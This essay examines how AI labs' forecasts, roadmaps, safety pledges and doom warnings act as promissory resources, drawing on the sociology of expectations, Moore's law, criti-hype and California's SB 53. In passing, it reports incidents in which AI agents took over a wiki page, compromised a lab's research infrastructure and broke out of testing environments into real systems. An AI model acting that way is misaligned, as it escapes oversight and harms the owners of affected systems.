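# How Promises and Hype Shape AI Labs' Safety Commitments and Research Agendas

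## What AI labs promise and what sociologists mean by an expectation

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini); Meta and xAI are also frontier labs. Besides selling access to their existing models, these companies often talk publicly about future ones, including how capable they will be, when they will arrive, what could go wrong and what the company will do about it. Investors, recruits, legislators and rival labs act on these statements long before anyone can check them.

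Sociologists of science have studied this kind of talk in gene therapy, nanotechnology and energy for about thirty years. Their central claim is that a widely shared belief about a technology's future can raise money, coordinate people and create obligations before the technology exists. Work applying this claim to AI labs is more recent, and safety is an awkward case. A lab's pledge to be careful and its warning that AI could be catastrophic are also statements about the future, and either may benefit the lab.

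### Four kinds of statement

A capability forecast is a claim about what AI will be able to do and roughly when. For example, TechCrunch's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* (October 2025) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying AI may be "less than a decade away from superintelligence". Superintelligence means AI that is far better than people at nearly everything.

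A research roadmap is a lab's dated plan for what it intends to build. That same month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set the goal of an AI "research intern" in 2026. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes him as also aiming for "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. A roadmap differs from a forecast because whoever issues it has some power to make it come true or to move the date.

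A safety commitment is a lab's public statement that it will take or refrain from some action to reduce risk. The standard example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger safeguards to stated levels of model ability. The company's log lists eight versions of the policy between September 2023 and May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

Labs also warn of danger. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), posted on September 6, says the company does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI takes over the work of improving AI.

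In practice, labs mix these kinds of statement. In that one post, OpenAI announced that it had reached the intern goal and repeated the March 2028 date. It also promised to slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, and called for a law requiring labs to publicly track their progress toward self-improvement. Days earlier, according to Fortune (2026), evidence had emerged of an incident OpenAI had failed to disclose, in which a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki page. Distinguishing the kinds is still useful because they fail in different ways. A forecast can be wrong, a roadmap can fall behind schedule, and a lab can break a commitment or quietly rewrite it. A warning is harder to judge, because if the disaster never comes, the warning may have been baseless or people may have listened.

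### What the law requires

Most safety commitments are voluntary. The lab writes the text, judges for itself whether it has complied, and can change the terms. The nearest thing to a common pledge is the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, which 20 companies signed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine such texts and rates the Seoul pledge and a model law drafted by Anthropic as the two with the lightest touch.

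Legislators have since made part of this practice mandatory. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), the law applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Only a few companies currently meet both conditions. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about risk or compliance, so companies can now be penalized for some safety claims that previously carried no legal risk. The penalty is modest, at most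 $1 million per violation, or about 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of the smallest company covered.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, follows the same model, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois enacted a third law in mid-2026, which adds yearly independent audits starting in 2028. The European Union relies on its AI Act of 2024 and an accompanying code of practice for general-purpose models. CSIS compared nine texts, including the European code, and found the same four duties in all of them: write a safety framework, assess the risks, mitigate them, and publish the framework, in redacted or summary form if necessary.

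Under SB 53, a covered lab must publish its framework and must not lie about keeping to it, but the lab still largely decides what the framework promises. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Californian approach as one in which companies design and disclose their own risk practices and government bodies check the claims. (One member of the writing group has since joined Anthropic, and one of the advisers has joined OpenAI.) According to Brookings, much of SB 53 codifies what the major companies already claim to do. A requirement to hire outside evaluators was added to the bill in July 2025 but dropped from the final text, under which developers need only disclose whether they used any. Moses (2026) writes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that nothing yet sets a substantive standard that a model must meet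 before release. That could change. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent verification and kill switches, and in November the state released its next steps in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

### The sociology of expectations

The academic study of such promises goes back at least to Harro van Lente's 1993 doctoral thesis on the dynamics of expectations in technological development. Scholars set up the Expectations Network in 2002 because, according to its *About the network* page, new fields such as stem cells and nanotechnology rely heavily on visionary claims, and the early hype often turns out to be vastly out of proportion to the results. The founding statement, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, appeared in July 2006 as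 a journal editorial by Borup, Brown, Konrad and van Lente.

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of AI companies' authority, sums up the editorial's argument as a loop. Promising a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make it more likely that someone will deliver the technology. Studying this loop requires the change of viewpoint that Brown and Michael (2003) urged on scholars in *A Sociology of Expectations*, from "looking into the future to looking at the future". In their study of xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients, they asked surgeons, researchers, policymakers and members of the public what they had once expected of the field, what they expected now, and how they used the difference, instead of trying to predict whether the organs would work.

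People act on claims that nobody can verify partly because others are acting on them. A fund manager who privately thinks that talk of superintelligence is overblown may still buy AI shares if every competitor is buying them, and a university may open an AI institute because its rivals have. A collective expectation is a belief about a technology's future that circulates publicly and that people act on, whether or not they privately hold it. *How the public imagines the energy future*, a study of non-experts' views on energy, similarly describes how an expectation stops being personal once enough people share it and becomes a pressure on present behaviour. *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) adds that such visions usually contain a script, with parts for other people to play. In the script in OpenAI's September post, human researchers supervise the automated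 researcher, lawmakers require disclosure, and an informed public decides how fast to go. If the others take up their parts, the promise becomes a task its makers must fulfil, a process known as the promise–requirement cycle.

A promissory resource is a statement about the future that brings its maker something now, such as money, staff, authority or freedom from regulation. *Blood, meat, and upscaling tissue engineering* describes an ordinary case, in which scientists working on laboratory-grown blood and meat use stories about where their work is heading to win funding and assemble teams from several disciplines. This is not disreputable, since a grant application has to describe results that do not exist yet.

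A statement is performative when it helps bring about, or prevent, what it describes. The textbook case is a rumour that a bank is about to fail, which makes the bank fail by leading depositors to withdraw their money. The field holds that technological promises often work the same way, but more slowly. *The Promissory Visions of DIYbio*, about amateur biology, even treats expectations as a constitutive part of innovation, though an engineer might see them as only publicity. Statements that help prevent what they describe matter just as much for AI. Borup and Konrad counted threats and risks as "negative" expectations, and noted in 2004 that most fields had far fewer of these than hopeful ones. *Promises Past and Future*, on gene therapy, cites research on low expectations, which can help manage the risk contained in "futures to be avoided". Frontier labs are unusual in producing so many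 hopes and fears about the same product, and some critics suspect that the fears also advertise it, which the historian Lee Vinsel calls criti-hype.

Hype is the hardest of these words to define. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, defines AI hype as any claim about performance or capability that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. This definition works for claims about models already on sale, but it would make nearly all forecasts hype, because nobody can test a system that hasn't been built. A more workable definition is expectations raised beyond what the evidence at the time supports. Hype in this sense need not involve bad faith. Thais attributes much hype to badly designed benchmarks and tests in controlled laboratory conditions, and some to outright deception.

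The phrase "at the time" matters because a claim can be hype when someone makes it and still come true. Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski (2024), in *Promises and Myths of Artificial Intelligence*, judged talk of an imminent breakthrough to be broadly exaggerated and expected AI to spread incrementally. Two years later, Singer and colleagues described striking advances in mathematics and coding, and models that had found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities, a danger that had been hypothetical.

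### Three questions about one promise

People arguing about AI labs tend to confuse whether a promise is true, whether its maker believes it, and what effects it has. OpenAI's promise of an AI research intern is a convenient example for separating these questions.

In October 2025 OpenAI set the goal of building what TechCrunch called an "intern-level research assistant". It reached the goal on schedule in September 2026, with a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August AI agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday in the company's research organisation, though people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Brown and Michael warn that people often redefine an old expectation to fit what happened, so the fair comparison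 is with the original wording. That wording seems close enough to what OpenAI later described.

Belief is harder to establish. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), a philosophical paper on the field's use of ambiguous language, concedes that it is sometimes unclear whether researchers believe what they say about their systems. A company's actions are better evidence of what it believes than its tone. TechCrunch described the two dates as internal timelines that OpenAI was tracking, and a company that plans its work around a date probably takes it seriously.

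OpenAI published its roadmap just as it completed its conversion to a public benefit corporation. The conversion removed limits in its nonprofit charter and opened new ways of raising capital. A date for an automated researcher is an obvious thing to show investors, so the timing makes the roadmap a plausible promissory resource, though it doesn't prove that any investor paid more because of the roadmap.

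None of these answers settles the others. A lab can profit from a prediction that is true, though people who notice the profit often conclude that the prediction is false. A sincere forecast can still be a sales pitch, and may raise more money than a cynical one. A prediction may also come true partly because it attracted money and staff, in which case its accuracy is weak evidence of foresight. Thais is concerned with truth, whereas the sociology of expectations, as *The UK COVID-19 contact tracing app* points out, makes no claims about the technology itself, so anyone who cites it to show that AI is overrated has misread it.

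### Would the lab have acted differently?

To show that an expectation had an effect, one has to show that things would have gone differently without it. Sociologists are cautious about making this claim. Brown and Michael insist on separating representations of the future from actual events, and *Between temporalities imaginaries and imagination*, a framework for analysing imagined futures, warns that such visions do not directly cause later outcomes.

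An episode from the summer of 2026 shows how hard it is to tell whether a safety commitment changed a lab's behavior. On August 7, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities as defined in the Preparedness Framework, the company's own safety commitments. It confined Astra to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the training workloads OpenAI analysed, but increased use of the hardware by other models offset about 85 percent of the drop. The restriction therefore changed which models OpenAI trained but barely changed how much it trained. The commitment may not have caused even that change, because less than three weeks earlier OpenAI had discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and a lab with no framework might have imposed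 similar restrictions after such a discovery.

Every kind of evidence about labs and their promises runs into this problem at some point. Theory suggests how an expectation could change a lab's conduct, but can't establish that it did in a given case. Close reading of texts can show that a lab told the public one thing and its investors another, but not why. Case histories can establish that a promise came before the money, or a pledge before a pause, but not that one caused the other. Auditors may find that a lab kept its word without knowing whether it would have done the same thing anyway. Scoring old forecasts against events helps show whether they were accurate or hyped, but reveals little about their effects. Experiments come closest to isolating a cause, because researchers can vary a warning and hold everything else fixed. However, their subjects are members of an audience reading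 a message in a survey, and the people who run labs face different pressures. Earlier technologies whose promises collapsed can be studied from beginning to end, but they differ from AI in ways that limit the comparison.

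## Theory: how a promise turns into an obligation

An expectation can change what a lab does only if somebody feels bound to act on it. The main account of how that happens is the promise–requirement cycle, which Harro van Lente developed in the 1990s, partly with his colleague Arie Rip, after following engineers to conferences, exhibitions and lectures. He wanted to explain why technologies develop in one direction rather than another. He concluded that engineers often start from a promise, and hurry because competitors have started from the same one. This differed from the standard explanation, which the engineers themselves gave, that they find a problem and solve it.

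### From a vague picture to a specification

Suppose a chemist announces that thin membranes will one day replace distillation, the energy-intensive boiling that chemical plants use to separate liquids. The promise commits nobody yet. It starts to matter when others accept it, which means only that they treat it as worth acting on. A ministry may accept the promise just because a neighbouring country has announced a membrane programme.

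The promise then enters an agenda, with a heading in a research programme, a budget and a project leader. Next, somebody has to specify how many litres an hour the membrane must deliver, at what purity and for what price. An engineer who never promised anything now has to meet these targets. Reviewers compare the project's results with the targets and ask the engineer to explain any shortfall.

Borup and Konrad describe the same shift from vague pictures of possible worlds to specific functions. They add that the requirements help define a "protected space", meaning funding and a project in which people can pursue the promise, so the obligation also protects the work. Van Lente found this at the Dutch chemicals company Akzo, where expectations both shaped a research project's agenda and protected the project. The cycle can then repeat, and successive rounds may bring the technology closer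 to what people said about it, though Borup and Konrad note that this does not always happen.

Obligations in this sense vary widely in strength. A scientist who has won a grant owes the funder a report. A company that fears falling behind feels compelled to act, but nobody can penalise it for doing nothing. A borrower who misses a payment can be taken to court. Van Lente's cases mostly concern the weaker obligations, but AI labs have also signed contracts based on their forecasts.

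### Membrane technology

In their 1998 study of membrane technology, a field that covers advanced ways of filtering liquids and gases, van Lente and Rip describe how people in the field kept asking about one another. They wanted to know what Shell was planning, what Japan's research programmes covered and how far the Californian companies had got. They talked about missing the boat and about trains nobody could stop. Each organisation took the others' efforts as proof that membrane technology was a real field, and its own response then became proof for everyone else. One interviewee even counted van Lente's research as proof, reasoning that if a university was writing the history of membrane technology, the field must be worth taking seriously.

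Advocates also used larger promises to support smaller ones. Someone with a new membrane material could point to the promise of membrane technology in general, and advocates of membrane technology could point to the common belief that technology always progresses. If some technology is bound to be the next important one, a firm or ministry only has to decide which. Van Lente argues that society gives engineers a mandate to make that choice. The mandate gives them freedom, but it also exposes them to blame if the country falls behind or the promise is not fulfilled.

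The study is good evidence of how people justified their decisions, but weaker evidence that the promise caused those decisions. A company may talk about its rivals and still have sound chemical reasons for buying membranes. Because the study covers only one field, it also cannot show how filtration would have developed without the excitement.

### Moore's law as a target

In April 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for at least a decade. He expected that by 1975 the cheapest way to make chips would put 65,000 components on each.

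In *Getting New Technologies Together* (1998), a book edited by Cornelis Disco and Barend van der Meulen, Van Lente and Rip argue that the technical procedures for making chips cannot explain why Moore's law held so well. In their account, it held because people judged their own work, and everyone else's, against it. Laboratories used the law to plan their work and put in extra effort when a chip seemed likely to be late. Firms used it to decide whether to develop products, such as calculators and compact disc players, that needed chips of the predicted capacity. Governments subsidised companies in danger of falling short. Companies in Japan, the United States and Europe all had reason to aim for the predicted capacity because their competitors were doing so.

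Moore's law shows unusually clearly how an agenda becomes a specification. Intel could not keep up the pace alone, because it depended on other companies for materials and manufacturing equipment. Lécuyer (2020) reports in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* that Moore and his closest associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry and set up national and then international roadmaps that fixed the direction and pace of innovation. Even equipment makers that had made no promise then had a schedule to meet. Lécuyer thinks that Moore designed the law as a tool for driving innovation, selling chips and beating rivals, and that it helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s. If so, the law was a promissory resource as well as a target.

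According to Mollick (2006), there was never a single Moore's law. In 1975 Moore changed his predicted doubling time from one year to about two. Between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s, the density of the standard memory chip doubled roughly every 26 months. Over twenty years, doubling every year multiplies the starting number by about a million, while doubling every 26 months multiplies it by about 600.

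Moore's 1975 graph also had a gap between 1965 and 1968. He was plotting the limit of what manufacturers could make and could find no chips from those years that came close to it, so it made sense to leave out the lesser ones. His partner Robert Noyce reprinted the graph in two widely read articles in 1977 without explaining the gap, and readers saw nearly two decades of uninterrupted growth.

Moore's law could have bound people even though its target moved, but this evidence bears on when it began to do so. Moore later recalled of his 1975 forecast that he didn't think "anybody was planning their business around it". According to Mollick, that changed in the following years, when the industry settled on a few standard products and foreign competition grew. By then, the law's partly undeserved reputation for accuracy made it natural to plan around.

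### Why people accept a promise

In the cases of membranes and microchips, people accepted the promise. Joly argues in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* that a promise must be both legitimate and credible for people to accept it.

He uses "legitimacy" to mean the reasons people have for freely giving up other options. Promoters usually supply these reasons by appealing to progress and urgency. At a 2004 conference, for example, a senior US Department of Commerce official said nanotechnology might feed the hungry and restore sight to the blind, among other benefits, and concluded that halting it would be unethical. Credibility concerns whether the promise can be fulfilled. A promise needs support from specialists to survive criticism from other scientists. Calling a trend a law, as with Moore's law, also adds credibility because it makes a schedule that people set and could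 change look like a fact of nature.

Van Lente says that technologies begin with a promise. Joly begins with a problem, but in his account the promoter defines that problem, so the two views are closer than they seem. In the 1980s, advocates of genetically modified crops presented them as the solution to world hunger. To make that convincing, molecular biologists had to portray conventional plant breeding as an old technology with little left to offer.

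Once enough people have accepted a promise, choosing anything else becomes harder. A technology with early funding gets cheaper as production grows and better as people use it, and other companies design their products to fit it. Joly again gives the example of modified crops, which he says shut out ecological approaches to farming that might have had wide benefits. Nobody can be sure which path was better, because nobody developed the ecological approaches as far.

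Whether people accept a promise also depends on how far they stand from the research. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a "certainty trough" in a 1990 book on the guidance of nuclear missiles. Those who do the research know how often experiments go wrong, so they are uncertain. Outsiders and supporters of rival technologies are uncertain too, often for moral, economic or political reasons. The people in between, who use the results without producing them, have the fewest doubts. (The trough is a dip in uncertainty, so confidence is highest there.)

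Brown and Michael applied MacKenzie's model to xenotransplantation, where early confidence had been remarkably high. In the early 1990s, one leading British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. By the time of the interviews, the trough had narrowed and far fewer people were confident. They also had to amend the model, because scientists who doubt their results in the laboratory often make strong claims when raising money. Brown and Michael treat researcher and entrepreneur as two roles that one person can play, with a different level of certainty in each.

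A failed promise does not necessarily discourage people from making the next one. Nearly everyone Brown and Michael interviewed agreed that xenotransplantation had promised too much, but they disagreed about what this meant for stem cells, the newer hope. A kidney surgeon blamed the biology of putting a pig's kidney into a person, which he called unnatural, and saw no reason to expect the same obstacles with stem cells. A biotechnology researcher at the Roslin Institute blamed the pressure on scientists to exaggerate to raise money, and he expected stem cells to hit the "same brick walls".

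The surgeon's explanation applies only to pigs and so casts no doubt on the new promise of stem cells, while the researcher's applies to any field that has to compete for funds. Both men were also taking part in what they described, since vouching for stem cells helps the field attract support and predicting disappointment makes this harder.

### A coordination example with invented numbers

This hypothetical example illustrates how a shared forecast can determine which outcome occurs. A lab needs a large computing cluster. Ten investors can each put in $1 billion, but the cluster will be big enough to be useful only if at least six do. If six or more invest, each of them gets back $1.5 billion, a profit of $0.5 billion. If fewer do, those who invested lose their $1 billion. Anyone who stays out neither gains nor loses.

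Each investor therefore needs at least five of the other nine to join. If p is the probability of that happening, the expected profit from investing, in billions of dollars, is

0.5p − 1(1 − p) = 1.5p − 1.

This is positive only if p is above two-thirds. Suppose each investor thinks every other investor has an even chance of joining, independently of the rest. The probability that at least five of the nine join is then one half. Each investor would expect to lose $250 million by investing, so nobody invests.

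Now a well-known figure publishes a forecast that AI will soon transform the economy. Each investor assumes that the others have read it, and raises their estimate of the chance that any one of them will join from 50 to 60 percent. The estimated probability that at least five of the others will join rises to 73 percent. The expected profit from investing is now about $100 million, so all ten invest.

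For the forecast to work, each investor only had to think that the others were somewhat more likely to act on it. No investor had to believe it, and it changed nothing about the lab or the cluster. Real investors can also coordinate by talking to each other, signing together or waiting until a large fund has publicly committed, so a forecast will matter most where these are difficult.

Investors' confidence in each other also cannot make up for poor odds of success. Suppose that even a fully funded cluster has only a 60 percent chance of working. An investor who is certain that all the others will join can then expect to get back 0.6 × $1.5 billion, or $0.9 billion, for each billion invested, so investors who know the odds will stay out. A forecast that overstates the odds could still bring in the money, but on average the investors would lose some of it.

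### Computing contracts as obligations

Frontier labs plan around a forecast that more computing power will yield better models. The forecast has a solid basis, since researchers have found that language models' errors in predicting text fall in a regular way with more computing, more data and larger models. They call these regularities scaling laws, a name that may make continued growth sound inevitable in the way Joly describes. But the laws only describe prediction errors, so a lab deciding how much computing to buy also has to forecast that fewer errors will make its models more useful and that customers will pay enough for the improvement.

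The lab cannot wait to find out whether its revenue forecast is right, because large data centres take a long time to build. It signs long contracts for computing capacity, which let suppliers borrow money, order chips and start construction. Several companies then depend on the forecast, and the lab has to earn the revenue it predicted in order to pay them.

Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026 disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune. If, purely for illustration, the payments were spread evenly over ten years, the company would owe nearly $90 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate, and it has other costs. Revenue had grown about twelvefold in a year, so it is not absurd to expect enough to cover the payments. But to meet its commitments, the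 company now has to achieve growth that it once only forecast.

A buyer that may cancel, postpone or resell its capacity is less firmly bound than one that must pay regardless, but the total amount committed does not show which terms apply.

These contracts may conflict with a lab's safety commitments. Suppose a lab decides a model needs three more months of testing. The delay costs it revenue, but it still has to pay its suppliers. Both the contract and the safety commitment rest on statements about the future, but a supplier can sue if it isn't paid, while usually nobody can sue a lab for breaking a voluntary pledge. California's SB 53 narrows this gap only slightly because its penalties are small.

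The promise–requirement cycle therefore suggests that a lab will tend to honor the contract when the two conflict. This prediction still needs testing. It could be wrong because a serious accident might cost a lab more revenue than a late release, and some customers may buy from a lab because it is careful.

### Objections to the theory

Critics can fairly complain that the theory fits any outcome. It can explain a technology that arrives by saying the promise mobilised the people who built it, and one that doesn't by saying the promise must have lost its credibility. Joly quotes the historian of science Steven Shapin as saying there is no limit to the factors that may help make a claim credible. This is probably true, but it makes it hard to predict which promises people will accept. *The business of expectations*, a study of organisations that trade in promises about technology, calls the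 existing approach useful but arguably partial, and asks why some promises have more influence than others.

The certainty trough has a similar weakness. Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI chief scientist who said that superintelligence may be less than a decade away, is about as close to the research as anyone, so MacKenzie's model predicts that he would be cautious. Brown and Michael could reply that he was speaking as an entrepreneur. Perhaps he was, but the model is hard to refute if any confident scientist can be reclassified that way. Brown and Michael themselves point out that the usual story, in which hopes start high and then fall, is circular. People take high hopes as a sign that a technology is young, and then explain the hopes by its youth.

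Testing the theory requires saying in advance what would count against it. Suppose Anthropic's revenue falls well short of what it promised. If the company cancels its computing contracts cheaply and changes little else, the promise was never much of an obligation. If it instead raises prices, cuts research that earns nothing, or releases models sooner to keep paying for those contracts, that would be some evidence for the theory.

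Another criticism is that sociologists of expectations neglect material limits. Van Lente and Rip's account of Moore's law is open to this criticism because it gives technical procedures such a small part in the explanation. Mollick attributes the growth in components per chip to larger chips, finer lines, cleverer design, and new materials and production methods, and engineers could not produce these just because they had a schedule to meet. In 1975 Moore expected charge-coupled devices, a new type of memory, to help keep the doubling time at one year for a few more years. They proved too sensitive to natural background radiation, and growth slowed almost immediately.

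Expectations can also be too pessimistic about materials. The industry expected photolithography, the usual method of etching circuits, to stop being useful by the mid-1980s. Some firms developed expensive replacements, but engineers kept improving the old method and it remained in use.

Other writers in the field do allow for such limits. Brown and Michael's interviewees described how researchers worked to overcome the most violent form of organ rejection and then met other immune barriers. Joly accepts that genes and electrons, like farmers and consumers, may not behave as the promoter planned. The theory is most defensible when it claims only that expectations influence what people attempt and how hard they try.

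A forecast that helped bring about an outcome is hard to distinguish from one that was simply right. Moore's law may include examples of both. If Moore was correct that nobody planned around his 1975 forecast, the two-year doubling he predicted arrived without anyone aiming at it. He also had inside knowledge, since the last point on his original graph came from a product Fairchild had not yet released. Later the industry did aim at the curve, and the pace stayed steady for almost two decades. Having a target may have steadied it, but so may standard products and stronger competition, which arrived in the same period.

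Accurate outside forecasts would not settle the matter for AI either, because an outsider may be right simply by predicting that everyone will pursue the same target. A lab's response to falling behind a published date is more informative. The date is probably influencing the work if the lab moves people and computing power onto the project to catch up, as van Lente and Rip say chip makers did. If the lab lets the date pass and carries on as before, the date was probably only a guess.

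## Theory: can a warning of danger work as a promise?

Membranes and microchips attracted money because people made hopeful claims about them. A lab that says its product might kill everyone appears to be doing the opposite. Critics have nonetheless argued since at least 2023 that such warnings work as advertising. Their argument has four steps:

1. A warning that AI could be catastrophic implies that AI is, or soon will be, extremely powerful.
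2. Investors, customers and officials draw that conclusion.
3. The lab gains money, staff or authority as a result.
4. This gain helps explain why the lab gives the warning.

A warning is a promissory resource if it benefits the lab now. The last step is a stronger claim, because it is about the lab's motive for giving the warning.

### From danger to power to money

Many product warnings imply weakness. A carmaker that recalls a model because its brakes fail is admitting that the car is worse than buyers thought. A warning that AI could cause extinction instead implies that the technology is powerful, since a feeble system could hardly do so. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) jokes that a technology able to end civilisation can surely deal with your work emails. Taken literally, this is a bad inference, because a virus might end civilisation without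 being able to do any office work. The labs' direst warnings also concern future systems, so customers learn little from them about the product on sale. The warnings matter more to investors, who are paying for the future systems.

The way people describe the danger can also make AI seem powerful. Ramón López de Mántaras, who founded Spain's Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, argues in SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026) that attributing human abilities to models makes them look more advanced and autonomous to investors and customers. Warnings about AI that schemes or resists shutdown often describe models this way.

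Powerful people draw different conclusions from warnings about AI. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders accepted that AI might threaten humanity and proposed banning superintelligence. President Trump called talk of such risks a "HOAX" designed to help China. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that a top Pentagon official also rejected the extinction warning. Investors who believe a warning may expect enormous profits, or new laws and lawsuits. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, says that stories of rogue AI impress investors, but the labs' fast-growing revenue impresses them too, and it is hard to separate the two effects. Experiments can at least test whether ordinary readers who are told that AI is dangerous infer that it is powerful.

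Even if investors do make the inference, a warning that AI is powerful raises the value of every AI company, including those that say nothing. A lab that wanted only a higher share price could leave the warnings to its rivals. To gain an advantage over them, it must also claim to be more careful, as Anthropic has long done. The danger then becomes a reason to give that lab money and authority.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, thinks this happened in Europe in 2023. Politicians negotiating the EU's AI Act had been discussing documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. He argues that executives, by talking about extinction, made those problems seem small and presented themselves as the only people able to control their systems. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated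 the warning and praised the industry's voluntary rules in the same speech. Kayser-Bril says she pushed to weaken the Act a few months later. The sequence fits his argument, but European companies and governments were also pressing for lighter rules for their own reasons.

A lab could benefit from its warnings even if it gave them for another reason. Suppose a drug company prints on the box that its painkiller is strong enough to be addictive. Buyers conclude that the drug works well, and sales rise, but the company printed the warning because the law required it.

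### Effect, function and intent

Critics of the labs often conflate three claims: that warnings bring in money (effect), that somebody gave the warnings to get the money (intent), and that the money keeps the warnings coming, whether or not anybody planned it (function).

Warnings of danger can help attract investment even if no founder gives them for that purpose. Suppose half of all founders of AI companies believe that AI is dangerous and say so, while the other half see no danger. Investors happen to prefer the worried founders. A few years later, worried founders run most of the large labs, and the public hears many warnings. Every founder was sincere, but investors' preference explains why so many of the successful ones are worried.

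In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) describes this kind of process using evolutionary game theory, in which more successful behaviour becomes more common without anyone having to reason about it. She warns against treating what a signal means as proof of what its sender intended. If the two are treated as the same, anyone who questions the meaning seems to be accusing the sender of bad faith.

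Labs also choose whom to promote. In September 2026, Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and safety committee. He had once led the company's work on alignment, the attempt to make AI reliably do what people intend, and he expects humanity to lose control permanently if anyone builds superintelligence without better alignment. His appointment alone doesn't show that OpenAI takes the danger seriously, because a company that only wanted to appear concerned would also want him on its board.

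Someone can make a claim without intending either to lie or to tell the truth. Tech Policy Press describes people who hype technology as indifferent to whether a claim is true, so long as it wins over investors and the media. A founder under pressure to tell an ambitious story might repeat a frightening forecast without asking whether they believe it.

### Criti-hype and the appeal of dark futures

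Lee Vinsel defined criti-hype as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He mainly criticized academics and journalists who accept a company's inflated account of its product and add alarm. For example, someone who writes that social media companies can control their users' minds is repeating those companies' pitch to advertisers. When Vice introduced a podcast with Vinsel, it admitted that its technology desk was often fond of this kind of writing.

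Other writers have since applied the term to the companies themselves. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, defines criti-hype as the use of exaggerated self-criticism to promote the power of technology. In this version, the companies make the criticism and intend it as promotion, whereas the critics Vinsel described mostly thought they were opposing the companies and promoted them by accident.

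Both versions assume the claim is inflated, so calling a warning criti-hype doesn't show that the warning is inflated. Jones says there is no evidence of recursive self-improvement. But the AI research intern that OpenAI had announced a month earlier is some evidence that AI is taking over the work of improving AI, even if people still direct it.

In *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, Audétat (2022) argues that gloomy predictions about AI spread so well in the 2010s because promises compete for scarce attention. By the late 1990s, economic growth had become a dull reason to fund research, so promoters began promising cures for cancer and machines the size of molecules. Eventually these promises seemed too good to be credible, and darker predictions attracted more attention. Audétat counts both concern and enthusiasm as popularity, and argues that funders find popular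 promises harder to ignore.

Audétat's main example is a 2013 study in which two Oxford researchers estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were at risk of automation. The Huffington Post ran a headline saying that 47 percent of all jobs "will be automated by 2034", and the figure soon appeared almost everywhere. In 2014 the Pew Research Center published predictions that new jobs would offset the losses, but hardly anyone noticed. According to Audétat, the excitement attracted investment in AI and pressured governments to produce national strategies.

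Something other than its gloom may have made the study popular. Audétat suggests that the Pew report failed to spread because it had no striking number. He also says that big technology corporations were the main source of such predictions, but most of the people he quotes are economists, bankers, consultants and authors. If people like these were the main source, the industry benefited unintentionally from frightening stories that others wrote.

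The excitement faded in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber car killed a woman in Arizona and the press exposed Cambridge Analytica's misuse of personal data in political campaigns. AI had seemed important because people imagined the disruption it might cause, but the crash made it look badly engineered. In the summer of 2026, by contrast, the warnings grew louder after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of testing environments and into real computer systems.

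Audétat also gives an older example of a warning that encouraged someone to build the thing it warned of. H. G. Wells, who had no financial interest in atomic bombs, published a novel in 1914 about a world war fought with them. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in the early 1930s, and it encouraged him to continue his work and to argue that others must build such a bomb before the Nazis did. Some AI labs reason much as Szilard did, saying that because the technology is dangerous, careful people should build it first.

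### The dispute after Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned in a post on X. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Coxon criticized the labs' safety work as unable to withstand the pressure of competition, but did not call it fake. He also objected to private companies deciding alone whether to build such systems.

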